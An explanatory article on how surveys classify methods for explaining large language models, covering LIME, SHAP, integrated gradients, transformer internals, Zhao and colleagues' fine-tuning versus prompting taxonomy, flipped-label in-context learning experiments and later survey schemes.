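# How surveys classify methods for explaining large language models

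## How were explanation methods classified before large language models?

Interpretability research, or explainable artificial intelligence, develops methods to help people understand how machine learning models behave. A machine learning model is a function whose parameters, the numbers inside it, are fitted to data rather than set by a programmer. If a model has only a few parameters, a person can read them and see why an input leads to an output. A large neural network has millions or billions, and a person learns very little by reading them. Large language models, which produce the text in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks of this kind, and researchers have devised many ways to explain what they do.

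Textbooks written for ordinary prediction models settled on a handful of distinctions for classifying explanation methods. Since 2023, surveys of language models have proposed other classifications, based on how people adapt the model to a task, the type of network, the part of the model under study, the research question, and whether the analyst looks inside the model. Much of the vocabulary in these newer schemes still comes from the older one.

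Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a standard classification of explanation methods (third edition, last updated in March 2025 according to its Leanpub page). In the introduction, Molnar dates the field's sudden growth to around 2015 and explains that he keeps to established methods because nobody could keep up with the new ones. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is an earlier and more sceptical treatment. Before chatbots became popular, there were already enough rival schemes for Speith (2022) to review the taxonomies themselves in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*.

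### The textbook distinctions

Molnar's *Methods Overview* first classifies methods by when interpretability is introduced. Under intrinsic interpretability, a model is simple or constrained enough that its own structure serves as the explanation. For example, a reader can see why a short decision tree rejected a loan application by following its branches. Post-hoc methods analyse a model after training. One such method, permutation importance, shuffles one column of the data, such as income, among the loan applicants and measures how much the model's error grows.

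Lipton makes almost the same distinction but divides the intrinsic side, which he calls transparency, into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that it always converges to a unique solution. A linear model with thousands of inputs still has the guarantee about training but is not simulatable, and one built on heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable.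 Molnar comes close to agreeing in his current edition, where he would use the phrase "entirely interpretable" only for very sparse regressions and very short trees, if at all.

Post-hoc methods divide further by how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method, such as permutation importance, needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method uses the internals of one kind of model. The LMU Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning gives the example of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a neural network's output and passes a relevance score back through the layers to the inputs. Such a method can exploit the network's structure but does not work on models with a different structure.

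The best-known distinction is scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. For example, a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a rejected applicant to get the loan. A global explanation concerns the whole model, which in practice usually means its average behaviour over a dataset. A typical example is the partial dependence plot, a curve showing how the average prediction changes as one input variable changes. In an earlier edition, under *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar also included explanations of a group of predictions, which fall between the two.

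The third edition of Molnar's book arranges these distinctions as a tree and divides only the model-agnostic branch into local and global methods. A saliency map, which colours the pixels of an image by their effect on its classification, belongs to the branch for neural networks, so the tree does not label it local even though it explains a single prediction. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, in the earlier edition, treats the same distinctions as separate questions, so a saliency map is post-hoc, model-specific and local at once. Separate questions are better for comparing methods because they show what methods on different branches of the tree have in common.

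That earlier page also has a criterion missing from the current overview, the form of the result:

| Form of the result | Example |
|---|---|
| A number for each input variable | Permutation importance |
| A plot for each input variable | Partial dependence plot |
| Model internals | The weights of a linear model |
| A data point | A counterfactual: the same applicant with a higher income |
| An interpretable model | A small decision tree fitted to the predictions of a complex model |

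(Textbooks call an input variable a "feature". Researchers on language models mostly keep that word for a property represented inside the model.)

Lipton's list of post-hoc approaches is shorter and mixes form with scope: explanations in words, visualisations, local explanations, and explanations by example, such as showing a doctor the past tumours that the model represents most similarly to the current one. He also warns that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. More recently, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour, as a third approach alongside these two. On Molnar's tree, mechanistic interpretability would be post-hoc and model-specific, since it analyses the internals of a trained network.

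### Scoring the inputs: LIME, SHAP and gradients

Three methods appear repeatedly in surveys of language models. All are post-hoc and local, and all do input attribution, which means scoring how much each part of the input contributed to an output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME deletes random subsets of its words, sometimes thousands of times, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, with one weight per word. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and a cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy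 on held-out data. The explanation highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will describe a model whose behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They also note that the presence or absence of image patches cannot express that a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro.

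SHAP came a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of object, a baseline value plus one contribution per input. They then asked for three properties. The baseline and the contributions should add up to the model's actual output. An absent input should get zero. And if a model changes so that some input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's score should not fall. Only one way of assigning contributions satisfies all three, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output. For $n$ inputs, with $v(S)$ standing for the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, the contribution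 of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average change in the output when input $i$ is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A sentiment classifier gives the phrase "not good" a probability of 0.20 of being positive. Given no words at all it outputs 0.50, given only "good" 0.90, and given only "not" 0.40. Two words can join in two orders:

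| Order | Change when "good" joins | Change when "not" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.90 − 0.50 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70 |
| "not", then "good" | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | **+0.10** | **−0.40** |

The two averages sum to −0.30, which is exactly the change from 0.50 to 0.20. Deleting each word separately from the full phrase would have given −0.20 for "good" and −0.70 for "not", a total of −0.90, three times the real change. The Shapley value of "good" is +0.10 even though adding it to "not" lowers the output from 0.40 to 0.20. The value is positive only because the average includes the order in which "good" arrives alone. Molnar warns more generally in *Shapley Values* that the value is an average over combinations of inputs and does not show what would happen if a particular input changed.

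The same four scores show how SHAP differs from LIME. An ordinary linear regression on them, which is LIME without the weighting by closeness, also gives +0.10 and −0.40, but its intercept is 0.65, so it predicts 0.35 for the full phrase where the classifier outputs 0.20. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, weights the regression so that it must match the classifier's output exactly for the empty and the full input. The intercept is then 0.50 and the prediction for the full phrase is 0.20.

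The uniqueness result holds only after someone chooses how to represent an absent word, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice has consequences. The example used an empty text as the baseline, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) also mentions for sentiment classification. Replacing absent words with a filler token or words from other texts can give different scores. Molnar shows a similar effect with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When one male was compared with all the penguins in the data, bill length had the largest effect on his predicted probability of being female, but when he was compared only with his own species, his low probability was mostly due to body weight.

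An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. Two words need 4 evaluations, ten need 1,024 and twenty need just over a million. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) would need about $10^{301}$, more than any computer could perform. In practice, people estimate the result by sampling random orders of the inputs. Each order of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs of the model, so a hundred orders take 100,000 runs to explain one output. People can also group the inputs into bigger units, such as ten paragraphs, which have only 1,024 subsets, but the result then gives no information about individual words.

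Gradient attribution avoids most of this expense by using the inside of the network. The gradient measures how much the output would move if each input number moved a tiny bit, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for all of them. In a language model each token enters as a list of numbers, so the usual practice is to combine the gradients for that list into one score per token. Plain gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

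$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

On the one-input network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the full change in output, as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues needed only 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each explanation.

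Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can still disagree. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. It is also hard to settle such disagreements by experiment because, as Molnar complains in *Saliency Maps*, nobody has a correct explanation to check the others against.

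SHAP also blurs the categories in this scheme. Linear regression is the standard example of intrinsic interpretability, but multiplying each input by its weight and subtracting the average of that product over the data gives Shapley values, the standard example of a post-hoc, model-agnostic method. Molnar points this out and advises readers not to get too attached to the categories.

### What a transformer computes

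Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. This account follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and covers transformers that generate text from left to right.

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions, one from a set of attention heads and one from a feed-forward block.

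An attention head moves information between positions. For the token at a given position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of their vectors, transforms the mix with a learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In "not good", a head could carry information about "not" to the position of "good". The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers that come out of the non-linear function are the neurons. Writing $x$ for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation, a layer does this:

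$$x_{\text{mid}}=x+\sum_h \text{head}_h,\qquad x_{\text{next}}=x_{\text{mid}}+\text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

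Since every block only adds to the residual stream and the final matrix is linear, each logit is, normalisation aside, a sum of contributions from the original token, each attention head and each feed-forward block. An analyst can ask how much one head raised the logit for "Paris" after "The capital of France is", which model-agnostic methods cannot be used to answer. Components, meaning any parts of the network that can be studied separately, can therefore be explained themselves and also used to explain the model's output.

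*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how language models are trained in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or upcoming text in a very large unlabelled collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, engineers can turn a pretrained network into a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning it on film reviews labelled positive or negative, often after adding a small output layer for the labels. Prompting does not change the parameters. The user describes the task in the input text, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. A base model has only been pretrained, while an assistant model, the kind behind a chatbot, has also been trained to follow instructions.

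### Where language models strain the scheme

The textbook scheme fits a fine-tuned sentiment classifier quite well, since the classifier does one task and outputs one number to explain, but it suits a language model that writes text poorly. At each step, such a model outputs probabilities over a whole vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more, and an answer takes many steps. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, scoring the contribution of every earlier token to every token of the answer produces 219,900 numbers. Researchers must also choose what the scores explain: the logit of each token, its probability, or some property of the answer as a whole. Systems often draw each token at random from the probabilities, which makes explanation harder. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines how this affects Shapley values. If the model generates a new answer each time a subset of the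 prompt is evaluated, the same subset can have different values, and the contributions no longer sum to the total. Storing one answer per subset restores the sum and saves computation, but it makes the model look less random than it is in use.

Language models also make global explanation difficult because one model does many tasks. Permutation importance on a loan model shuffles the income column and measures how much worse the model predicts defaults. A language model's input has no such columns, since the fortieth token may be a verb in one prompt and part of a telephone number in the next. There is also no single error to measure, because the same parameters translate, summarise and write code depending on what the user asks. Averages over a set of film reviews describe only how the model handles film reviews. For language models, Zhao and colleagues use "global" to mean a broad understanding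 of how the model works overall. This is much looser than an average effect over a dataset, so very different kinds of methods can be called global.

Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. In the textbook scheme, a person applies a method to a model and gets an explanation back, but here the explanation is more of the model's own output. Molnar partly anticipated this in *The Future of Interpretability*, where he imagines a credit program telling a bank employee that the applicant has too many credit cards, though he also predicts there that model-agnostic tools will dominate. Lipton included explanations in words among his post-hoc approaches, but his main example used a second model, trained to imitate what human players had said about their moves in a game. He noted that its explanations might be plausible without describing how the first model chose.

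## Does it matter whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted?

Zhao and colleagues think it does. Their 2023 survey classifies explanation methods first by whether the model is fine-tuned or prompted, and then by the kind of explanation each method gives.

| How the model gets its task | Next division | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Local explanation | Input attribution, attention, examples, explanations in words |
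| Fine-tuning | Global explanation | Probing, neurons, concepts, mechanistic interpretability |
| Prompting | Base models | In-context learning, chain of thought, representation engineering |
| Prompting | Assistant models | Role of fine-tuning, hallucination, uncertainty |

Zhao and colleagues associate the fine-tuning paradigm with models of up to about a billion parameters, such as Google's BERT, which engineers train further on labelled examples of one task. The prompting paradigm usually involves larger models, including base models such as GPT-3 and assistant models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

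The names are a little confusing. Zhao and colleagues call both halves of their scheme "training paradigms", although prompting involves no training. "Fine-tuning" is the name of one half, but the other half also covers it. Assistant models are fine-tuned too, to follow instructions in general rather than to do one labelled task.

### The fine-tuning half

The first group of local methods is input attribution. Besides LIME, SHAP and gradients, Zhao and colleagues include layer-wise relevance propagation and leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and records how the output changes. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the model was trained on. A question-answering model may even become more confident after its question is shortened until no person could answer it.

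Attention-based explanations are a separate class. Analysts plot the weights that attention heads give to earlier words, or combine those weights with gradients. Researchers disagree about whether the weights explain anything. Some found that attention often missed the words that other methods rated as most important. Others replied that changing attention weights without retraining the model is a biased test. Zhao and colleagues say this debate has lasted so long because there are no agreed evaluation criteria.

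Explanations by example include adversarial examples, counterfactual explanations and training data attribution. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make the model fail. SemAttack, a method for generating these, cut BERT's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by replacing 5% of the words. Training data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced an output. The last local class is explanation in words, which in this half of the scheme usually comes from a separate model trained on explanations that people wrote.

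Among global methods, probing trains a small classifier on a model's internal activations to see what information they contain. Probes on BERT-like networks tend to find word-level grammar in the lower layers and sentence-level grammar and meaning in the higher ones. A successful probe may have learned the task on its own, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on an unrelated control task. Neuron analysis looks for single neurons that respond to some property. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the text that activates each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone. The descriptions predicted activity well for more than 1,000 neurons. Concept-based methods measure how strongly an output depends on an idea such as "positive adjectives", which the analyst defines by giving examples. The last global method, mechanistic interpretability,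 looks for circuits, which are connected subsets of components or features that together carry out some behaviour.

### The prompting half

For base models, two of the three classes are things a model does. In-context learning is picking up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, and chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The third class, representation engineering, is a method for finding directions in activation space that correspond to high-level concepts, and using them to read or change behaviour. Zhao and colleagues describe work by Zou and colleagues, who found such a direction for honesty. Adding it to the activations could make a model answer honestly, and subtracting it could make the model lie.

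The three classes for assistant models are all research topics, and one is the role of fine-tuning. Researchers on this topic ask whether an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining or from later instruction training. Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen instructions, without reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues call the resulting assistant's performance comparable to GPT-4's. Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate the outputs of stronger ones, and found that the imitators picked up the style but did not improve at factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge comes from pretraining and that instruction training mainly helps to bring it out.

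Hallucination is the production of false or nonsensical text. Studies under this heading mostly look for causes, such as rare facts or duplicated text in the training data. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model performed like one half its size when repeats made up a tenth of its training data. Researchers studying uncertainty try to measure how confident a model is. They ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or combine the probabilities of the tokens in its answer.

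### The reasons for the break

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why prompted models need new kinds of explanation. One is that methods that need many runs or gradient calculations become infeasible at hundreds of billions of parameters. The survey *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) makes the same point about SHAP, but it cites Zhao and colleagues for it and so adds no separate evidence.

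Explaining a large model can take a lot of computation, but this is because of the size of the network and the length of the text. A model with 70 billion parameters takes no less computation to explain after someone has fine-tuned it for a single task. Engineering can also reduce the computation needed. Zhao and colleagues report that Anthropic used an approximation to extend training data attribution to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Limited access is more closely tied to prompting, because companies often let outsiders prompt a model without publishing its parameters. Those outsiders can't compute gradients, so they can use only model-agnostic methods, and they pay for every run.

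They also argue that a large model's reasoning is too intricate for a simple surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, to capture, but they cite no experiment for this. LIME only has to match the model near one input, where even a very complicated model could be close to linear. Researchers have to check this case by case, for small classifiers as well as large models.

The remaining reason Zhao and colleagues give is that prompted models rely on reasoning, which makes "localized or example-specific explanations much less meaningful". This claim fits poorly with their recommendation of chain of thought as a more suitable kind of explanation, because a chain of thought accompanies one particular answer. A patient who gets a worrying answer from a medical chatbot wants to know about that answer, however much reasoning went into it. The only work Zhao and colleagues cite for the claim is a set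 of experiments on in-context learning.

### The flipped-label experiments

When a model is given a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and then labels a new review correctly, it may have learned the rule from the examples. Or it may have learned to recognise positive reviews during pretraining, and used the examples only to determine what kind of answer to give. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance only slightly, which supports the second possibility.

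Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the two possibilities in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* by flipping the labels in the prompt. In sentiment analysis, for example, every positive review in the prompt carried the label "negative", and vice versa, while the labels used for scoring stayed correct. A model that relies on what it already knows should still score well above 50%, while one that follows the examples should score well below. They used six tasks with two labels each, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, with 16 examples per label in the prompt and 100 test items per task.

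The small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the examples were flipped. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, which had up to 175 billion parameters, fell to about the level of guessing but not below it. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained successor, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Flipping every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped examples most of the time.

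In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

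Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction training. Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 percentage points at the smallest size, but worse at following flipped labels. When labels were flipped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never dropped below chance. This gives some support for treating base and assistant models separately, though text-davinci-002 also had instruction training and followed flipped labels readily. The researchers did not compare text-davinci-002 with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether instruction training was the only difference.

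Zhao and colleagues interpret the results as a form of symbolic reasoning, independent of what the model learned about the labels in pretraining. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) gives another explanation, based on a theoretical analysis with supporting experiments. It argues that small models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while large models use more of them, which makes them more sensitive to noise. Accuracy scores alone cannot show whether a model that calls a glowing review "negative" because the prompt did so is reasoning from the examples or is too easily influenced by them.

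Later results also complicate the link with size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran a similar test on open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct labelled film reviews with 92.5% accuracy when the example labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. The second figure is close to guessing, and the far larger GPT-3 had also fallen only to about that level, though with 32 examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that on some tasks even models of about 1.2 billion parameters learned from flipped examples, when scored with the flipped answer as correct. Some of these models were not transformers in the usual sense.

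The experiments show that in some models, examples in the prompt override earlier learning, and that model size, instruction training and the task all affect this. They do not show that explaining a single answer has become less meaningful. If anything, a user has more reason to ask which parts of the prompt produced an answer when it might have come from either the examples or pretraining.

In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave models four labelled film reviews, flipped the labels, and used input attribution to see whether the labels in the prompt became more or less important. For GPT-2, a small model whose parameters are public, they used integrated gradients. The labels became less important in all 20 test cases, a statistically significant result. For an InstructGPT model, they used LIME because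 they had no access to the parameters. The labels became more important in 16 of 20 cases, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

The data don't fully support Zhao and colleagues' description of this as a contrast between small and large models, because each model had its own attribution method and the contrast could come partly from the methods. The LIME scores were also very rough. To save money, Liu and colleagues used only 5 neighbours (altered copies of the text) for each explanation, where LIME can use thousands, and many of the resulting scores were zero. This study is the survey's best illustration of the cost problem. In it, researchers also applied the two standard local methods to prompted models and got a usable answer where they could afford enough computation.

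### Methods that cross the line

Zhao and colleagues begin their discussion of in-context learning with the study by Liu and colleagues, and their discussion of chain of thought with a study that uses gradient attribution. Zou and colleagues read concepts from activations with linear probes. Much of the prompting half therefore applies methods from the fine-tuning half to new questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that researchers widely use global methods on prompted models.

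Mechanistic interpretability fits the division worst. Zhao and colleagues place it under fine-tuning, but much of the language-model research they cite there is about text-generating models that were not fine-tuned for a single task. Examples include a circuit analysis of how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions, and the work on induction heads. When a first name that appeared earlier with a surname comes up again, an induction head makes the surname more likely as the next token. Zhao and colleagues report the hypothesis that such heads are the source of in-context learning, but they cover in-context learning itself under prompting.

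Later research has made this separation harder to maintain. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that when the labels are unrelated to the task, a model first solves the task and then maps its answer onto the label it has been shown. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, tried to reverse-engineer where the network connects inputs to labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats two of the classes together, using a single mathematical model to predict how behaviour changes when people add examples to the prompt and when they push the activations in a chosen direction, as in representation engineering. On a flipped-label task with financial news, the predictions had a correlation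 of 0.96 with the language model's actual behaviour.

Hallucination and uncertainty cause a different problem as headings, because they are not kinds of explanation. Hallucination is something to explain, and researchers can study it with probes, training data attribution or varied prompts. A paper that trains a probe to detect hallucinated words fits under both probing and hallucination, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them. A confidence score helps a user judge how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't give a reason for the answer. These headings are useful to readers with a practical problem, but they don't classify methods.

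### What the division gets right

The best argument for the division is that people ask different questions about fine-tuned and prompted models. If an engineer flips every label in a fine-tuning set, the classifier learns the opposite task, and there is little to explain. If the engineer flips the labels in a prompt instead, the result depends on the model and the number of examples. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 96% to 73% with four flipped examples and to 17% with eight. The textbook distinctions between methods don't cover this new question of how much the prompt affects a model's output relative to its pretraining.

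Zhao and colleagues also separate the two paradigms when they discuss how to evaluate explanations. For fine-tuned classifiers they describe measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation ranks as most important. Then

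$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r),$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text with those words removed. As an invented example, a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. Without the top-ranked words this falls to 0.30, and with those words alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. That is a good result, since the chosen words matter a great deal and are nearly enough by themselves.

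These measures do not work on a paragraph of reasoning, which has no ranked words to remove. For prompted models, Zhao and colleagues describe other tests, such as whether a person who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. But this difference comes from the form of the explanation. Fine-tuned models can also be explained in words, and Zhao and colleagues say the removal measures fail on those explanations too. One alternative they describe is to insert words that change the prediction and check whether the explanation mentions them. That test appears in the fine-tuning half of their evaluation chapter, although it would suit a prompted model just as well. Classifying methods by the form of the result, as Molnar once did, would predict the right kind of evaluation better than classifying them by training paradigm.

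Fine-tuned and prompted models can perform very differently on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, especially on data unlike their training examples. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reach their answers in different ways, and call for research comparing the explanations, which nobody had done properly at the time. Researchers would need to use the same methods on both kinds of model, since otherwise any difference could come from the methods, as it could in Liu and colleagues' work.

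### Whether the boundary still holds

In 2023, small models were usually fine-tuned, which changed their parameters for one task, and returned a label. Large models were usually prompted, which left their parameters unchanged, and returned text. Zhao and colleagues could therefore use a billion parameters as a rough dividing line between the two paradigms, although the GPT-2 model that Liu and colleagues prompted had only 124 million.

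Size has since become a poor guide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in-context learning first appeared in models with around 100 billion parameters, and that this threshold keeps falling as methods improve. The smallest assistant model in Krishna Kumar's tests, an instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma, had one billion parameters, which is the old dividing line.

People also now fine-tune and prompt the same models. In *LiTEx* (2025), researchers fine-tuned BERT and a close relative to sort written explanations into eight categories, and they prompted four assistant models, including GPT-4o and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct, to do the same task. They then fine-tuned the same Llama model on labelled examples with LoRA, a technique that saves computing resources by training only a small number of added parameters. The result is an assistant model fine-tuned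 for a single task, which meets the definition of both paradigms. Nothing in the scheme explains why LIME should suit the Llama model after this training but not before it.

Fine-tuning still differs from prompting because it changes the model's parameters. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines in-context learning by the fact that the parameters stay fixed, and lists several competing theories of how it works, including Bayesian inference and a process resembling gradient descent. An analyst should know whether fine-tuning or prompting produced the behaviour under study. But people now do both to the same model, often one after the other, so the distinction is a weak basis for classifying models or methods.

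Newer surveys tend to make this distinction at a lower level of their classifications. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides work on explaining language models into input attribution, the knowledge inside the model, and the role of training samples. It groups pretraining, fine-tuning and learning from a few examples under the last of these, as stages at which data can affect a model. Zhao and colleagues published their survey in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in February 2024. That same month, three of them and other colleagues released *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which instead sorts the research by whether it concerns the model's architecture, its internal representations or its training. Induction heads and in-context learning now appear in the same section, as do probing and representation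 engineering.

### How a later review reused the scheme

The older scheme has nevertheless been used outside interpretability research. Mezzi, Mertzani and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Output?*, review ways of connecting AI-generated content to the people who prompted it and to the data behind it, mainly for copyright purposes. They sort the techniques into four groups: content identification (such as watermarks), explainability methods, data traceability, and security-based techniques (such as digital signatures). Their table lists two entries under explainability, "Fine-tuning paradigm" and "Prompt paradigm". These are ways of adapting a model rather than techniques for explaining one, whereas the other rows name tools.

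The text that follows is more informative but keeps the scheme's weak points. Mezzi and colleagues place hallucination and uncertainty under an additional type of explanation and leave out mechanistic interpretability. They also turn the argument about scale into a flat statement that earlier methods become ineffective as models grow. That claim is stronger than most of the evidence in the original survey supports, and it conflicts with the survey's remark that global methods remain in wide use.

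The most useful method for their purpose is training data attribution, which they recognise directly connects an output to the training data. The scheme they borrowed puts this method in the fine-tuning half. But the lawsuits they discuss are mostly about generative systems that people prompt, including ChatGPT, so a reader who followed the scheme would look in the prompting half and not find the method. Yet the largest application of it that Zhao and colleagues describe is Anthropic's work on large language models of up to 52 billion parameters, far above the size they associate with fine-tuning.

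## Can methods be sorted by local and global scope, or by type of transformer?

Other surveys classify methods regardless of how people adapt the model to a task. *From Understanding to Utilization*, the 2024 survey by Haoyan Luo and Lucia Specia, uses the standard distinction between local and global explanation as its main division, whereas Zhao and colleagues applied it only to fine-tuned models. Two surveys from 2025 sort methods by the type of transformer the methods explain.

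### Local and global as the main division

| Branch | Class | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Local analysis | Input attribution | LIME, SHAP, gradients, splitting of token vectors |
| Local analysis | Transformer blocks | Attention heads, feed-forward blocks |
| Global analysis | Probing | Knowledge, representations |
| Global analysis | Mechanistic interpretability | Circuits, causal tracing, projection onto the vocabulary |
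| Uses | Separate branch | Model editing, better performance, controlled generation |

Luo and Specia define local analysis as explaining how a model generates a specific prediction for a given input. Input attribution clearly fits. As well as LIME, SHAP and gradients, they include methods that split a token's vector at a given layer into parts, one from every token of the input. If $x_{i,k}$ is the part of token $i$'s vector that comes from token $k$, and the input has $N$ tokens, then

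$$x_i=x_{i,1}+x_{i,2}+\dots+x_{i,N}.$$

Some methods split a token's vector into parts, one from each input token. In "not good", for example, the vector for "good" has one part from "good" and another from "not". The length of each part measures how much that input token contributed. Attention heads only mix vectors, so their output is easy to split up. Feed-forward blocks apply a non-linear function, so many of these methods ignored them until researchers found ways to approximate the function.

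The other local class covers single components, because following a token's vector through the layers shows in detail how the model processes an input. An analyst can see which words in a sentence an attention head attends to, or which words a feed-forward block makes more likely. Luo and Specia describe research suggesting that feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of each layer's parameters, work like a memory in which one part of the block responds to certain patterns in the text and a matching part raises the scores of certain words.

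The same part of the block responds to the same pattern in every text, so that finding is not about any one prediction. Luo and Specia even classify as local analysis a method that interprets parameters directly, without running the model on an input. They also cite this work under global analysis, along with several other studies from the section on transformer blocks.

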